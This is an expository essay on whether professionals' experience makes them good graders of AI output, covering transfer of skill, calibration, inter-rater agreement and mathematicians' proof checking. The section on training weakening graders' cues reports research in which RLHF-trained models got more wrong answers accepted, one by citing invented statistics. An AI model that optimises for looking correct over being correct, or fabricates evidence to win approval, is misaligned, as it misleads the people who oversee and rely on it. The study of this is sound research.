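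People also make the opposite mistake. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes an admissions committee whose ratings of the students it selected had a correlation of only 0.19 with faculty's later ratings of them. A formula did better, but not well. Psychologists often conclude from results like these that formulas are a poor method and that the study used the wrong judges. They may overlook that nobody could have predicted the students' performance much better from their applications. The committee had also presumably turned away the weakest applicants, and a narrower range of students usually lowers the correlation, so the 0.19 doesn't show how well the committee would have predicted the performance of everyone who applied.

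Kahneman and Klein infer from political forecasters' consistent failure that the problem lies in the environment. This is plausible, but consistent failure doesn't prove it. Baseball teams also misjudged players, even though the statistics contained better cues. Before researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses, a formula based only on the published signs of infection would have made infections look less predictable than they were.

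If a person or formula reliably beats chance on new cases, the task has some validity. It's much harder to show that a task has none, because someone may yet find a better cue. The case that share prices are unpredictable is unusually strong because there is also a reason to expect predictions to fail, which is that investors compete to use any information that would help.

In jobs where nobody ever learns the outcomes, researchers can't calculate Re, G or C. They can still calculate Rs from the judgments alone, so an employer could find out which graders are consistent. Those graders may not be the most accurate, however. Consistency and accuracy tended to go together across the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, but consistency had no relationship to accuracy among Goldberg's 29 psychologists, who all judged the same patients.

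## When judgment learned on one kind of case is used on another

A teacher may have marked thousands of essays, all written by students. If she now marks essays from an AI system, her judgment will be good only if what she learned from student essays also holds for the system's. Hogarth and colleagues built their 2015 account of kind and wicked environments around this problem. They distinguish the setting where people acquire information (L, for learning) from the setting where they use it (T, for target).

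Statisticians often avoid the problem by assuming that the cases they have and future cases are random samples from the same population. A person at work can't rely on that assumption and has to decide whether today's cases are the same kind as yesterday's.

### Six ways in which L and T can compare

Hogarth and colleagues describe six possibilities, using the example of a manager who hires people on the strength of a test. Driving offers a more everyday example of each:

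- Case A (L = T): the settings match perfectly. A driver who has learned which pedal is the brake can rely on it tomorrow.
- Case B (L ≈ T): the settings match apart from chance. A commuter who has driven the same route for years can predict tomorrow's journey fairly well, though an accident could still delay her.
- Case C (L is part of T): some kinds of case are missing from the person's experience. Someone who has driven only in summer doesn't know how far a car slides on ice.
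- Case D (T is part of L): the range of cases has narrowed and the person hasn't noticed. A commuter who bases her estimate on the whole year forgets that schools close in August, and leaves home too early.
- Case E (L and T overlap): each setting has something that the other lacks. A learner has always driven in daylight, with an instructor who warns her of hazards, and now drives home alone at night.
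- Case F (L and T have nothing in common): someone predicts the traffic from a horoscope.

Cases A and B count as kind because any mismatch is due to chance. The rest are wicked. The selector who saw only the applicants he had accepted, after the company had trained them, was in case E. For case D, Hogarth and colleagues imagine that the local university has lowered its admission standards. The manager doesn't know this and still expects its graduates to include some excellent candidates.

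A kind environment in this sense can still produce poor predictions. Judgments in case B may be less accurate than in case C if case B has enough chance variation. But more experience helps with chance variation, because good and bad luck tend to average out. The driver would learn nothing about ice from ten more summers on the road. Change doesn't always make an environment wicked. A commuter who has paid attention for several years will know that the roads are quieter in August.

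People usually assume that L and T match. Hogarth and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the assumption takes little effort and that a rough answer is often good enough. It is also hard to know what to do instead. The summer driver may know that ice is dangerous but not how much earlier to brake, and a grader may know that AI drafts differ from human ones but not which of her habits to change.

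### How far skill travels

Psychologists call it transfer when people use something learned in one task or setting in a different one, and they have argued for more than a century about how much of it occurs. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of paper rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. The practice helped much less with the new figures than with the kind people had trained on. Thorndike argued that learning carries over to the extent that two tasks share "identical elements", an idea that Hogarth and colleagues see as close to their own. On this view, learning tennis should help with squash only where the strokes are the same.

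William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 chess experiments illustrate how narrow a skill can be. The researchers showed players a chess position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage vanished when the pieces were scattered at random. Fernand Gobet and Simon later combined a number of such experiments and found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Even so, the masters' seemingly exceptional memory is mostly knowledge of the patterns that occur in real games.

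Detterman (1993) took the extreme position that people rarely transfer what they learn. He granted that this sounds astounding, because civilisation seems to have advanced by applying old principles to new situations. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes views ranging from Detterman's to the claim that transfer is everywhere if we know where to look.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci thought that researchers disagreed about transfer partly because they were comparing very different things. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), they classified studies of transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what the person carries over: the type of skill, the kind of change in performance that researchers look for, and how much the person has to remember without help. The other six concern how far apart the two situations are in field of knowledge, place, time, purpose,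 social setting and modality (for example, learning by reading and then having to speak). They concluded that looking for a single figure for how well skills transfer between distant situations would be a mistake.

When a tax lawyer grades AI memos at home, the work is close to her old practice on some of these dimensions and far from it on others. She still deals with tax law and reads documents, but she may be working alone, for a different purpose and years after leaving practice. The demands on her memory depend on the task. If she is asked only for an overall score, she has to remember to check that the memo gives the right filing deadline, unlike when a rubric lists that check.

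### The case for wider transfer

People can apply a skill to a wider range of cases when they understand why their methods work. In the 1980s the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate as long as conditions stay the same, from adaptive experts, who understand their procedures well enough to change them. A cook who has only memorised a recipe may be stuck without eggs, but one who knows that the eggs hold the mixture together can look for a substitute. An engineer who understands why beams fail can check a design unlike any she has seen. This kind of knowledge should help in grading AI output, because an inference that would be wrong in a person's work is also wrong in an AI's.

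Experts may also sense that a case is unfamiliar, as the fire commander did. A chess master would probably see at once that a random board hadn't come from a real game, even if she couldn't remember where the pieces stood.

But this helps a grader only when the case looks strange. A random chess position does, but an AI memo usually looks much like the human memos she already knows. If the memo has a mistake where human writers seldom make one, she may not sense that anything is wrong.

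Habits from an old task can also cause errors in a new one, which psychologists call negative transfer. For example, a British driver in France may look the wrong way at a junction. Learners typically correct such habits as they gain experience, and other drivers will soon warn this one by honking. A grader who never finds out which drafts were flawed gets no such warning, so her old habits could last much longer.

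### From producing work to judging it

Many professionals who grade AI output have spent most of their careers producing their own work. Much of what they know is useful in grading. Someone who writes proofs for a living, for example, knows what the terms mean and which theorems are true. But authors get information that readers don't. A mathematician writing a proof may try a step, find that it doesn't go through, and spend a week on the difficulty. Afterwards she knows exactly where the argument is delicate. Someone grading the finished proof sees none of those failed attempts and has to work out which of the confidently stated steps need a closer look.

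Authors also know where their facts came from, so scholars seldom have to ask whether the references in a colleague's paper exist, and may never have formed the habit of checking. This may explain why few experts checked citations in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026). The experts judged an AI system's answers to questions about scholarly papers. They all compared the answers with the papers, and they were exacting about numbers, tables and mathematics. But when the system gave full citations, only one expert in ten set out to check whether the citations were correct. Others came across wrong ones by accident. With so few experts, the proportion is only a rough guide.

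People can sometimes judge well what they can't produce. A diner who can't cook can still notice that the soup is too salty. Years of producing work may be neither necessary nor enough for grading it, and which skill matters probably depends on the kind of error. Some professionals, such as editors and examiners, have also spent years looking for faults in finished texts, though mostly texts by human authors.

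### When polish stops telling good work from bad

Experienced readers often take careful writing as a sign of careful thinking, which can be reasonable when the writers are human. Suppose a professional reviews 1,000 drafts by colleagues. Half of the drafts are sound, and 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones are polished. She will see 400 polished drafts that are sound and 100 that are flawed, so 80% of the polished drafts are sound.

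She then grades 1,000 AI drafts. Half are again sound, but now 95% of both the sound and the flawed drafts are polished. That makes 475 polished drafts that are sound and 475 that are flawed, so a polished draft has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as any draft in the set. She can no longer use polish to judge whether a draft is sound.

If she accepts the polished drafts and rejects the others, she will be right about 800 of the human drafts but only 500 of the AI ones. If nobody corrects her, she may still feel 80% sure each time. In the notation of Hogarth and colleagues, she has moved from case B to case F for this cue. Her other cues may still work, and she can also check the substance of the drafts.

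The damage depends on how many of the flawed drafts are polished, not on how many drafts are polished overall. If 95% of the sound AI drafts were polished but only half of the flawed ones, a polished draft would still be sound about 66% of the time. The cue would also be weaker if she got all 2,000 drafts together and couldn't tell which came from the AI system. A polished draft would then be sound about 60% of the time.

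These figures are invented, but something similar seems to have happened in scientific publishing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. They estimated from the wording of the abstracts which authors had used a language model, and measured how complex the writing was from the length of its sentences and words. They also recorded which papers from 2023 onwards had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

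Papers with more complex writing were more likely to get published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. So a reader who had learned from human papers to respect complex prose would have judged AI-assisted papers less accurately than someone who ignored it.

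The study can't show that AI assistance caused the reversal. Researchers with weaker results may have relied more on language models. The detection method would also miss authors who heavily edited the AI's text, and the data predate more advanced reasoning models. Kusumegi and colleagues measured quality by the decisions of editors and reviewers, which suggests that complex prose did not simply persuade these experts. The experts may have found the weaknesses by reading the substance, though the study doesn't show how they decided.

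Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can't rely on the writing will turn to the author's reputation and institution. A grader of AI output usually can't do that, because all the drafts may come from one system.

Medical answers can also be good in form but wrong in substance. *CLExEval* (2026) found that the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini gave full lists of possible diagnoses with plausible reasons even when its underlying deduction was wrong.

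### How training can weaken a grader's cues

Graders may themselves help make polish a less reliable sign of correctness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kinds of answers graders prefer. If graders give higher marks to polished answers, training will tend to make every answer more polished, including the wrong ones. The same could happen to any other feature that graders reward in place of correctness.

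*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. It compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model had such training. The researchers hired 35 people through a freelancing site to judge answers to questions about long passages. Most of them described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged computer programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

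Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved their work more often. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For wrong programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

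The evaluators' usual checks had become less useful. When judging a program, they often looked first for familiar errors, such as code that reaches past the end of a list, but the trained model was less likely to make these. They then ran a few simple tests, and wrong programs could pass them all. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. On the reading task, the untrained model would sometimes argue for one answer and end up defending the other, which exposed its mistake. The trained model was more consistent, and in one case an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

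Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in how the models had been trained. On the reading task, the automatic judge that rewarded the model had no access to the story, so it couldn't determine which answers were correct. The model received only the beginning of each story, which didn't contain enough information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. Training under these conditions could teach the model to sound convincing, but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

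Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected these faults in one of the two versions of the reading task and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. They didn't repeat the part of the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and object only that the original experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

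The criticism seems right, so the original percentages are not a sound estimate of what normal training does. But the criticism concerns how the models came to write as they did, and the evaluators did accept more of their wrong answers. The results still suggest what can happen when people lack their usual warning signs and have little time. The average passage was several thousand words long, so few people could have read it properly in three minutes. Experienced professionals with more time might have done better.

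### Learning new cues

Much of the recent research on professionals and AI text tests whether they can tell when AI wrote something. Long experience of human writing doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, where guessing would give about 50%. In a much smaller study, seven instructors did little better than chance at telling machine-written student questions from real ones.

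People who know AI writing well can do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people with a lot of experience using language models to write caught 92.7% of AI-generated articles and wrongly suspected only 3.3% of the human ones. They knew which words AI systems overused, whereas less experienced readers suspected any fancy word. The less experienced readers also expected human writing to be more grammatical, but humans made more grammatical mistakes. Regular users may have learned these signs easily because they always knew which text the AI had written.

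Recognising AI writing is a different skill from finding its mistakes. Someone can know that models overuse the word "crucial" without knowing whether a sentence containing it is true. Graders normally don't need to recognise AI writing, because they already know the text came from an AI system.

*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) comes closer to measuring error detection. It compares people with different levels of skill in using AI and counts how many of the AI's failures were invisible, roughly meaning that nothing in the conversation showed the user had noticed. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the highly skilled. But the highly skilled also had failures in 64% of their interactions, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Multiplying the two rates gives about 21 invisible failures per 100 interactions for the least skilled and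 14 for the highly skilled, a much smaller gap. Skilled users may also be more willing to complain about errors that others notice and ignore. Even so, the results suggest that practice with AI matters separately from knowledge of a subject.

Immediate feedback can correct mistaken ideas about AI text fairly quickly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages and asked which one a human had written. The participants began with mistaken beliefs about AI writing, such as that its style would be rigid. Those who learned after each pair whether they were right became more accurate and better at knowing when to be confident. Participants who got no feedback until the end made the most errors when they felt surest.

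Each participant judged only 17 pairs, apart from a few attention checks, so the learning was quick. But Milička and colleagues could give feedback immediately because they knew who had written every passage. Training graders this way to find errors would require a set of AI drafts whose errors were already known, and in difficult subjects other experts may need a long time to find those errors.

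## Comparing professions by measured accuracy

Researchers have measured how well people in many professions judge, but the result depends on the measure. Physicians in one study could tell which patients were more likely to have pneumonia, but overestimated how likely it was. A clinic could have relied on their estimates to see its riskiest patients first, but would have bought too much medicine if it had used them to decide how much to order.

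### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that prove right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 200 days, it rains on about 140 of them. Discrimination is the ability to give different judgments to cases that turn out differently. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the forecasts can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

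Someone can also discriminate well and have poor calibration. Plous, in the psychology textbook chapter *Overconfidence*, imagines a person who is right 50% of the time when 70% sure, 60% when 80% sure, and 70% when 90% sure. This person is always overconfident by 20 points, but their confidence still shows which answers are more likely to be right. Anyone who knew this could subtract 20 points, but no such correction would help the forecaster who says the same thing every day.

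Averages can hide poor calibration. Suppose someone is 60% sure of half their answers and 100% sure of the rest, and gets 80% right in both groups. Their average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, yet they are too cautious about the first group and too sure of the second. A researcher has to group the answers by confidence to see this, and Plous thinks a reliable check takes hundreds of judgments. Probably few professionals have written down that many probabilities.

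### The Brier score

The statistician Glenn Brier devised a score that reflects both calibration and discrimination. To calculate it, write each forecast as a number from 0 to 1, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the result, and average over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, so lower is better. The score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

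- Calibration error is the squared gap between each probability the judge stated and how often the event happened when the judge stated it, averaged over all the forecasts.
- Resolution measures discrimination. It is the squared gap between how often the event happened at each stated probability and how often it happened overall, averaged in the same way. A bigger gap is better, so the formula subtracts it.
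- Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends on the cases and not on the judge, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the base rate is 50%.

Suppose three people judge a set of claims, half of which are true:

| Judge | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, and is right 70% of the time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
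| Says 70% or 30%, and is right 70% of the time | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The judge who says 90% or 10% knows something about the claims, but is so overconfident that they score no better than the judge who always says 50%. A judge with the same knowledge who says 70% or 30% instead scores better, because those estimates are less confident.

Brier scores from different professions are hard to compare because outcomes are more uncertain in some professions than in others. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "10%" every day scores 0.09. That looks far better than the 0.21 scored by the judge who says 70% or 30%, but it takes no skill. It's fairer to measure how much each person improves on the score of someone who always states the base rate. The judge improves on it by 16%, from 0.25 to 0.21, and the forecaster doesn't improve on it at all.

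### Agreement when nobody knows the answer

All of these measures need outcomes. Employers often lack outcomes for AI output, but they can still measure inter-rater agreement, or how often independent graders give the same item the same mark. The agreement rate can make graders look better than they are if they pass nearly everything. For example, two graders who each pass 90 of 100 answers might agree on 84, but they would have agreed on about 82 if each had picked their 90 at random.

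Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each grader failed ten answers, with only two in common. If each had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68.

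Graders with a high kappa can still be wrong. Larrick and Feiler mention that an astrologer can reason consistently about how the stars affect people without making accurate predictions. Two astrologers who learned from the same handbook could agree on every prediction, which would give them a kappa of 1, even if the predictions were wrong.

An employer can also compare a grader's own marks with each other. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau suggested in 2003 that skilled judges should give different judgments to different cases and the same judgment when a case is repeated. To test for consistency, an employer could include a few memos twice. This would expose a careless grader, but someone who just gave longer memos higher marks would pass. Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, also object that the approach has no theory for telling whether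 two problems are similar in real work, where the context can vary greatly.

### Forecasters, bridge players and physicians

American weather forecasters are a well-known example of good calibration. The National Weather Service began publishing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for precipitation and temperature. By 1984, when they reviewed the field in *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, researchers had evaluated very large sets of forecasts. According to Larrick and Feiler, when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

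Statistical methods may have helped the forecasters. By 1984 the Weather Service was also using them to produce probabilities for many kinds of weather, and a forecaster who sees such a probability before making a judgment has a good starting point. Few lawyers or policy analysts have anything similar.

Gideon Keren found in 1987 that expert bridge players were also close to perfectly calibrated. Other studies found the same for experienced horse-race bettors, and found little or no overconfidence among professional oddsmakers. People in all these groups judge many similar cases and soon find out what happened.

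Physicians did less well. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981, reprinted 2009) studied physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, and Plous calls their overconfidence substantial. But they recognised that some symptoms were better evidence than others. Like the judge who said 90% or 10%, they seem to have had real knowledge but given inaccurate probabilities.

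Some of the overestimation may be reasonable, because a missed case of pneumonia can kill the patient, while an unnecessary X-ray does much less harm. A physician who says "80%" may mean "we had better check". The clinic would still need to know this before using the number as a probability.

The difference between physicians and forecasters may also come partly from the difficulty of their cases. Plous describes an experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. The participants were right 53% of the time but 68% sure on average. Across several such studies, overconfidence was greatest when accuracy was near chance and shrank as accuracy rose towards 80%. Above 80%, people were often underconfident. So two equally careful professionals could differ in calibration just because one has harder cases.

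Physicians may also agree about a patient's risk but disagree about the diagnosis. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski and his co-authors found that most physicians seemed to have a cut-off probability above which they acted as if the patient had pneumonia, and that these cut-offs varied a good deal. Suppose two physicians both think a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia. If one has a cut-off of 20% and the other 40%, only the first will treat the patient as having it.

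Graders who must pass or fail a memo could see the same problems but still disagree, and have a low kappa, because they use different cut-offs. An employer could check for this by asking each grader how likely the memo is to contain a serious error. If their answers are similar, the graders need a common cut-off more than training in the subject.

### Shanteau's lists

For a broader comparison, Kahneman and Klein turned to *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992), a review that tried to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. Psychologists who studied decisions had found that experts made flawed judgments, while cognitive scientists had found experts better than novices in almost every respect. Shanteau noticed that the two groups had mostly studied different experts. The decision researchers had concentrated on people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and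 the cognitive scientists on experts in subjects such as physics, where the thing being judged stays the same. He thought both groups' conclusions were correct but incomplete.

Kahneman and Klein report how he classified the professions:

- Good performance: livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
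- Poor performance: stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.
- Good at some tasks and poor at others: physicians, nurses and auditors.

Practising lawyers and policy analysts don't appear in these lists. Lawyers don't belong with court judges, or policy analysts with intelligence analysts, because the jobs are different. A judge who sets bail has to predict what a defendant will do, whereas a lawyer who reviews a contract mainly has to understand what it says.

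Shanteau also listed features of tasks that go with good or poor performance:

| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | The thing judged changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
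| Repeated tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
| Objective analysis possible | Only subjective analysis |
| Problem divides into parts | Problem doesn't divide into parts |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

A soil judge, who estimates how much sand and clay a sample contains, has most of the advantages. The sample doesn't change during the examination, and a laboratory can measure it afterwards. A personnel selector has to predict how someone will behave over several years in a job that may change.

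Experts do better where people expect some errors, possibly because they can then admit mistakes and learn from them. A professional whose clients expect perfection may prefer not to look for their own mistakes.

Grading AI output has features from both columns. A legal memo doesn't change while the grader reads it, and it divides into separate claims, but if it recommends a new tax, the grader must also judge how taxpayers will behave.

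### Good at one task and poor at another

Kahneman and Klein believe that people in most professions have what they call fractionated expertise, which is skill at some of their tasks and little or none at others. Physicians, nurses and auditors all have it. Even weather forecasters, who are excellent at predicting rain, are less successful at predicting hail.

Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable (the money that customers owe) but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. This is probably because an auditor can ask a customer whether a debt is real and get an answer, while fraud is less common and the people responsible try to hide it. If one client in 50 had committed serious fraud, an auditor with ten clients a year would see a case every five years on average, and might miss it and never find out. Kahneman and Klein got the example from Shanteau in a personal communication,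 so it is an informed observation but not a measured result.

Skill can vary even within a single judgment. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, suggested that studies of experienced auditors got mixed results partly because many of the studies treated each judgment as a single act. An auditor has to choose which evidence to look at and then decide how much it matters, and experience may help more with one of these than the other. Similarly, an experienced lawyer grading a memo might quickly find its weakest argument but misjudge how serious the weakness is.

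Kahneman and Klein focused on different causes of fractionated expertise. Klein thought mainly of people who do the same task throughout their careers but sometimes meet an unfamiliar case, such as a physician seeing a disease for the first time. Kahneman was more concerned about people who use their knowledge for a new purpose. A psychotherapist may know a patient well and get plenty of feedback on how the patient reacts from week to week. This can make the therapist confident in predicting how the patient will be in five years, although therapists get little feedback on such predictions, and get it late.

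Some professionals seem to recognise the limits of their skill. In Klein's experience, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to judge matters outside their field, and a structural engineer will name someone who knows more about a particular material. Kahneman and Klein suggest that such caution develops where methods are standard, feedback is clear and mistakes have direct consequences. But they also say that both professionals and observers find it hard to see where real expertise ends. A grader's willingness to say "I can't judge this part" is therefore a good sign, though its absence is harder to interpret, because the grader may be able to judge all of the work.

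### How far to trust the lists

According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau looked for features that separated the professions where experts did well from those where they did poorly. He therefore chose the features after seeing the results, which is a reasonable way to form a theory but doesn't test it. Someone who already knows that personnel selectors perform poorly may be quicker to call their work unpredictable. To test the theory, researchers could rate the tasks of professions he hadn't compared, and only then measure how well their experts perform.

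The features also tend to occur together. A soil sample is physical, stays the same and can be tested in a laboratory, so the success of soil judges can't show which of these features matters most. Test pilots and weather forecasters do well even though the conditions they deal with keep changing, which suggests that some features, such as stability, aren't essential. Feedback and predictability have better support than the other features in the table, because other research has examined them separately.

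Researchers also judge performance by different standards. According to Kahneman and Klein, those who admire experts tend to compare ordinary professionals with the best people in the field, while sceptics compare professionals with the best available formula. An experienced clinician could easily do better than a novice but worse than a formula. If cognitive scientists compared physicists with novices and decision researchers compared psychologists with formulas, the lists may partly reflect the choice of comparison. Physicists might look less impressive if they were compared with a good computer program.

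This can't explain everything, because clinical psychologists have sometimes failed to beat novices too. Plous describes a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp in which 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates read a case study in four parts. After each part they answered the same multiple-choice questions about the patient. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly. After the first part, participants got 26% of the answers right and were 33% sure on average. They grew more confident with every part they read, but not significantly more accurate. A study of eight psychologists working from one written case is weak evidence about the profession, but the result fits where Shanteau's lists place clinical psychologists.

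Fractionated expertise is also a reason to be careful with the lists, which mostly give a whole profession one verdict. Shanteau himself later put more emphasis on particular tasks, arguing with Dalgleish in *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) that researchers should assess experts on the tasks their field requires, not on general characteristics supposed to apply in every field. A court judge might decide accurately whether a document meets a legal requirement but be poor at predicting who will reoffend. The verdicts can also go out of date. Later studies, for example, have given a more favourable picture of intelligence analysts' forecasts.

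Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also argue that professions differ because their tasks differ. They attribute low competence to poor feedback, outcomes that are hard to measure, and a lack of accurate assessment tools or decision aids. This explanation puts more weight on measurement than Shanteau's table does, and employers can sometimes improve measurement. For example, a company that records which errors later turn up in AI memos can then give its graders feedback.

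Thomas and Lawrence also discuss why people with expert knowledge who decide quickly don't always perform better, which they call the process–performance paradox. Someone can know a subject well and have a practised way of working but still judge inaccurately. An interviewer can test a prospective grader's knowledge by asking for an explanation of a difficult point of law. To test accuracy, the interviewer would need to hand over some memos with known errors and count how many the grader finds. The same applies to professions that Shanteau rated highly. His rating of mathematicians, for example, doesn't show how often they miss a mistake in someone else's proof.

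## Mathematicians

Shanteau listed mathematicians among the experts who perform well, and they get excellent feedback on part of their work. A proof is a chain of statements, each of which has to follow from earlier ones or from something mathematicians already know. A single counterexample shows that a statement is false. For example, someone might claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This works for 5, 13 and 17 but fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

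A mathematician who hopes a step is true can often test it within minutes on small cases like these. Students also question steps in lectures, and journal referees, the experts who review papers, send back objections.

Mathematicians get much less feedback on a paper once it is in print. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) distinguish reading a proof to check it from reading it to understand it. People who read to understand usually start by assuming the proof is right, because of who wrote it or where it appeared. An author may therefore hear no objections because no reader checked the proof.

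Errors can therefore go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw. The theorem was true, but nobody had a correct proof until 1976.

Even a counterexample may not quickly settle whether a theorem is false if the counterexample is complicated. Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991, and Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998. Simpson hadn't found the faulty step in the original proof, so the mistake might have been in his counterexample. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until 2013.

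An employer might ask a mathematician to check one step of an AI proof, decide whether the whole proof is valid, or judge whether the result matters. Practice prepares mathematicians best for checking steps. A whole proof is harder to judge because one bad step can invalidate it. If a proof has 50 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 60%. A referee who misses a bad step learns of it only if somebody else finds it later. It can take decades to learn whether a result matters. An influential mathematician who calls a question important may also make it important by encouraging others to work on it.

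### How well mathematicians judge short proofs

Researchers in mathematics education used to assume that mathematicians nearly always agree about whether a proof is valid. Keith Weber tested this in 2008 by giving eight research mathematicians four short proofs that other researchers had used with students. According to Inglis and Alcock, all eight agreed about two of the proofs, one dissented on another, and two dissented on the last.

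Inglis and Alcock used the same four proofs and added two more. They showed all six proofs on a screen to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University while hidden cameras recorded where each person looked. Participants took as long as they wanted, then called each proof valid or invalid and said how sure they were.

The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs, out of six, that contained clear mistakes. All of them rejected the one that depended on the false claim about remainders, compared with 55% of the students, although the two groups spent about the same time on the proofs. So experience does seem to help people find a definite error.

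The mathematicians disagreed about the other three. Five of the 12 rejected a proof that earlier researchers had described as "The Real Thing". The 12 split six to six over a calculus argument about the number *e*. Two of them picked at random would have agreed about that argument only 45% of the time.

The cameras also showed that the mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly between consecutive lines. In the proof about remainders, the mathematicians made about 15 more of these back-and-forth checks at lines that needed an unstated reason than at lines that didn't, while the students made five more. The mathematicians were probably looking for the reason the author had left out, which is a useful habit in a grader.

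But mathematicians aren't always right about their own methods. Several of Weber's participants said they skimmed a proof for the general idea before going back to the details. The eye-tracking study found no such skimming. On average, half the reading time had passed before a mathematician first looked at the last line. One mathematician said she usually skimmed first, just after her eye movements had shown that she hadn't. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no skimming with research-level papers either. Employers who ask graders how they check proofs may therefore get sincere but inaccurate answers.

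### Missed errors and different standards

Mathematicians might disagree about a proof because some of them missed an error, or because they want different amounts of detail. Inglis and Alcock suggest that two people who disagreed because one had missed an error would probably agree soon after talking.

For short proofs, different standards seem to explain more of the disagreement. The mathematicians agreed on clear mistakes but disagreed where people could reasonably argue about what a proof needs. One rejected a proof because its parts were in the wrong order. Another couldn't tell which definition of logarithms the calculus argument used, though she expected the argument to work. A third thought that argument was probably valid but worried about how much it assumed.

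A larger study supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about one argument in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, which suggests that the two fields have different standards. But those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they had noticed a definite fault, while the others knew they might have missed one.

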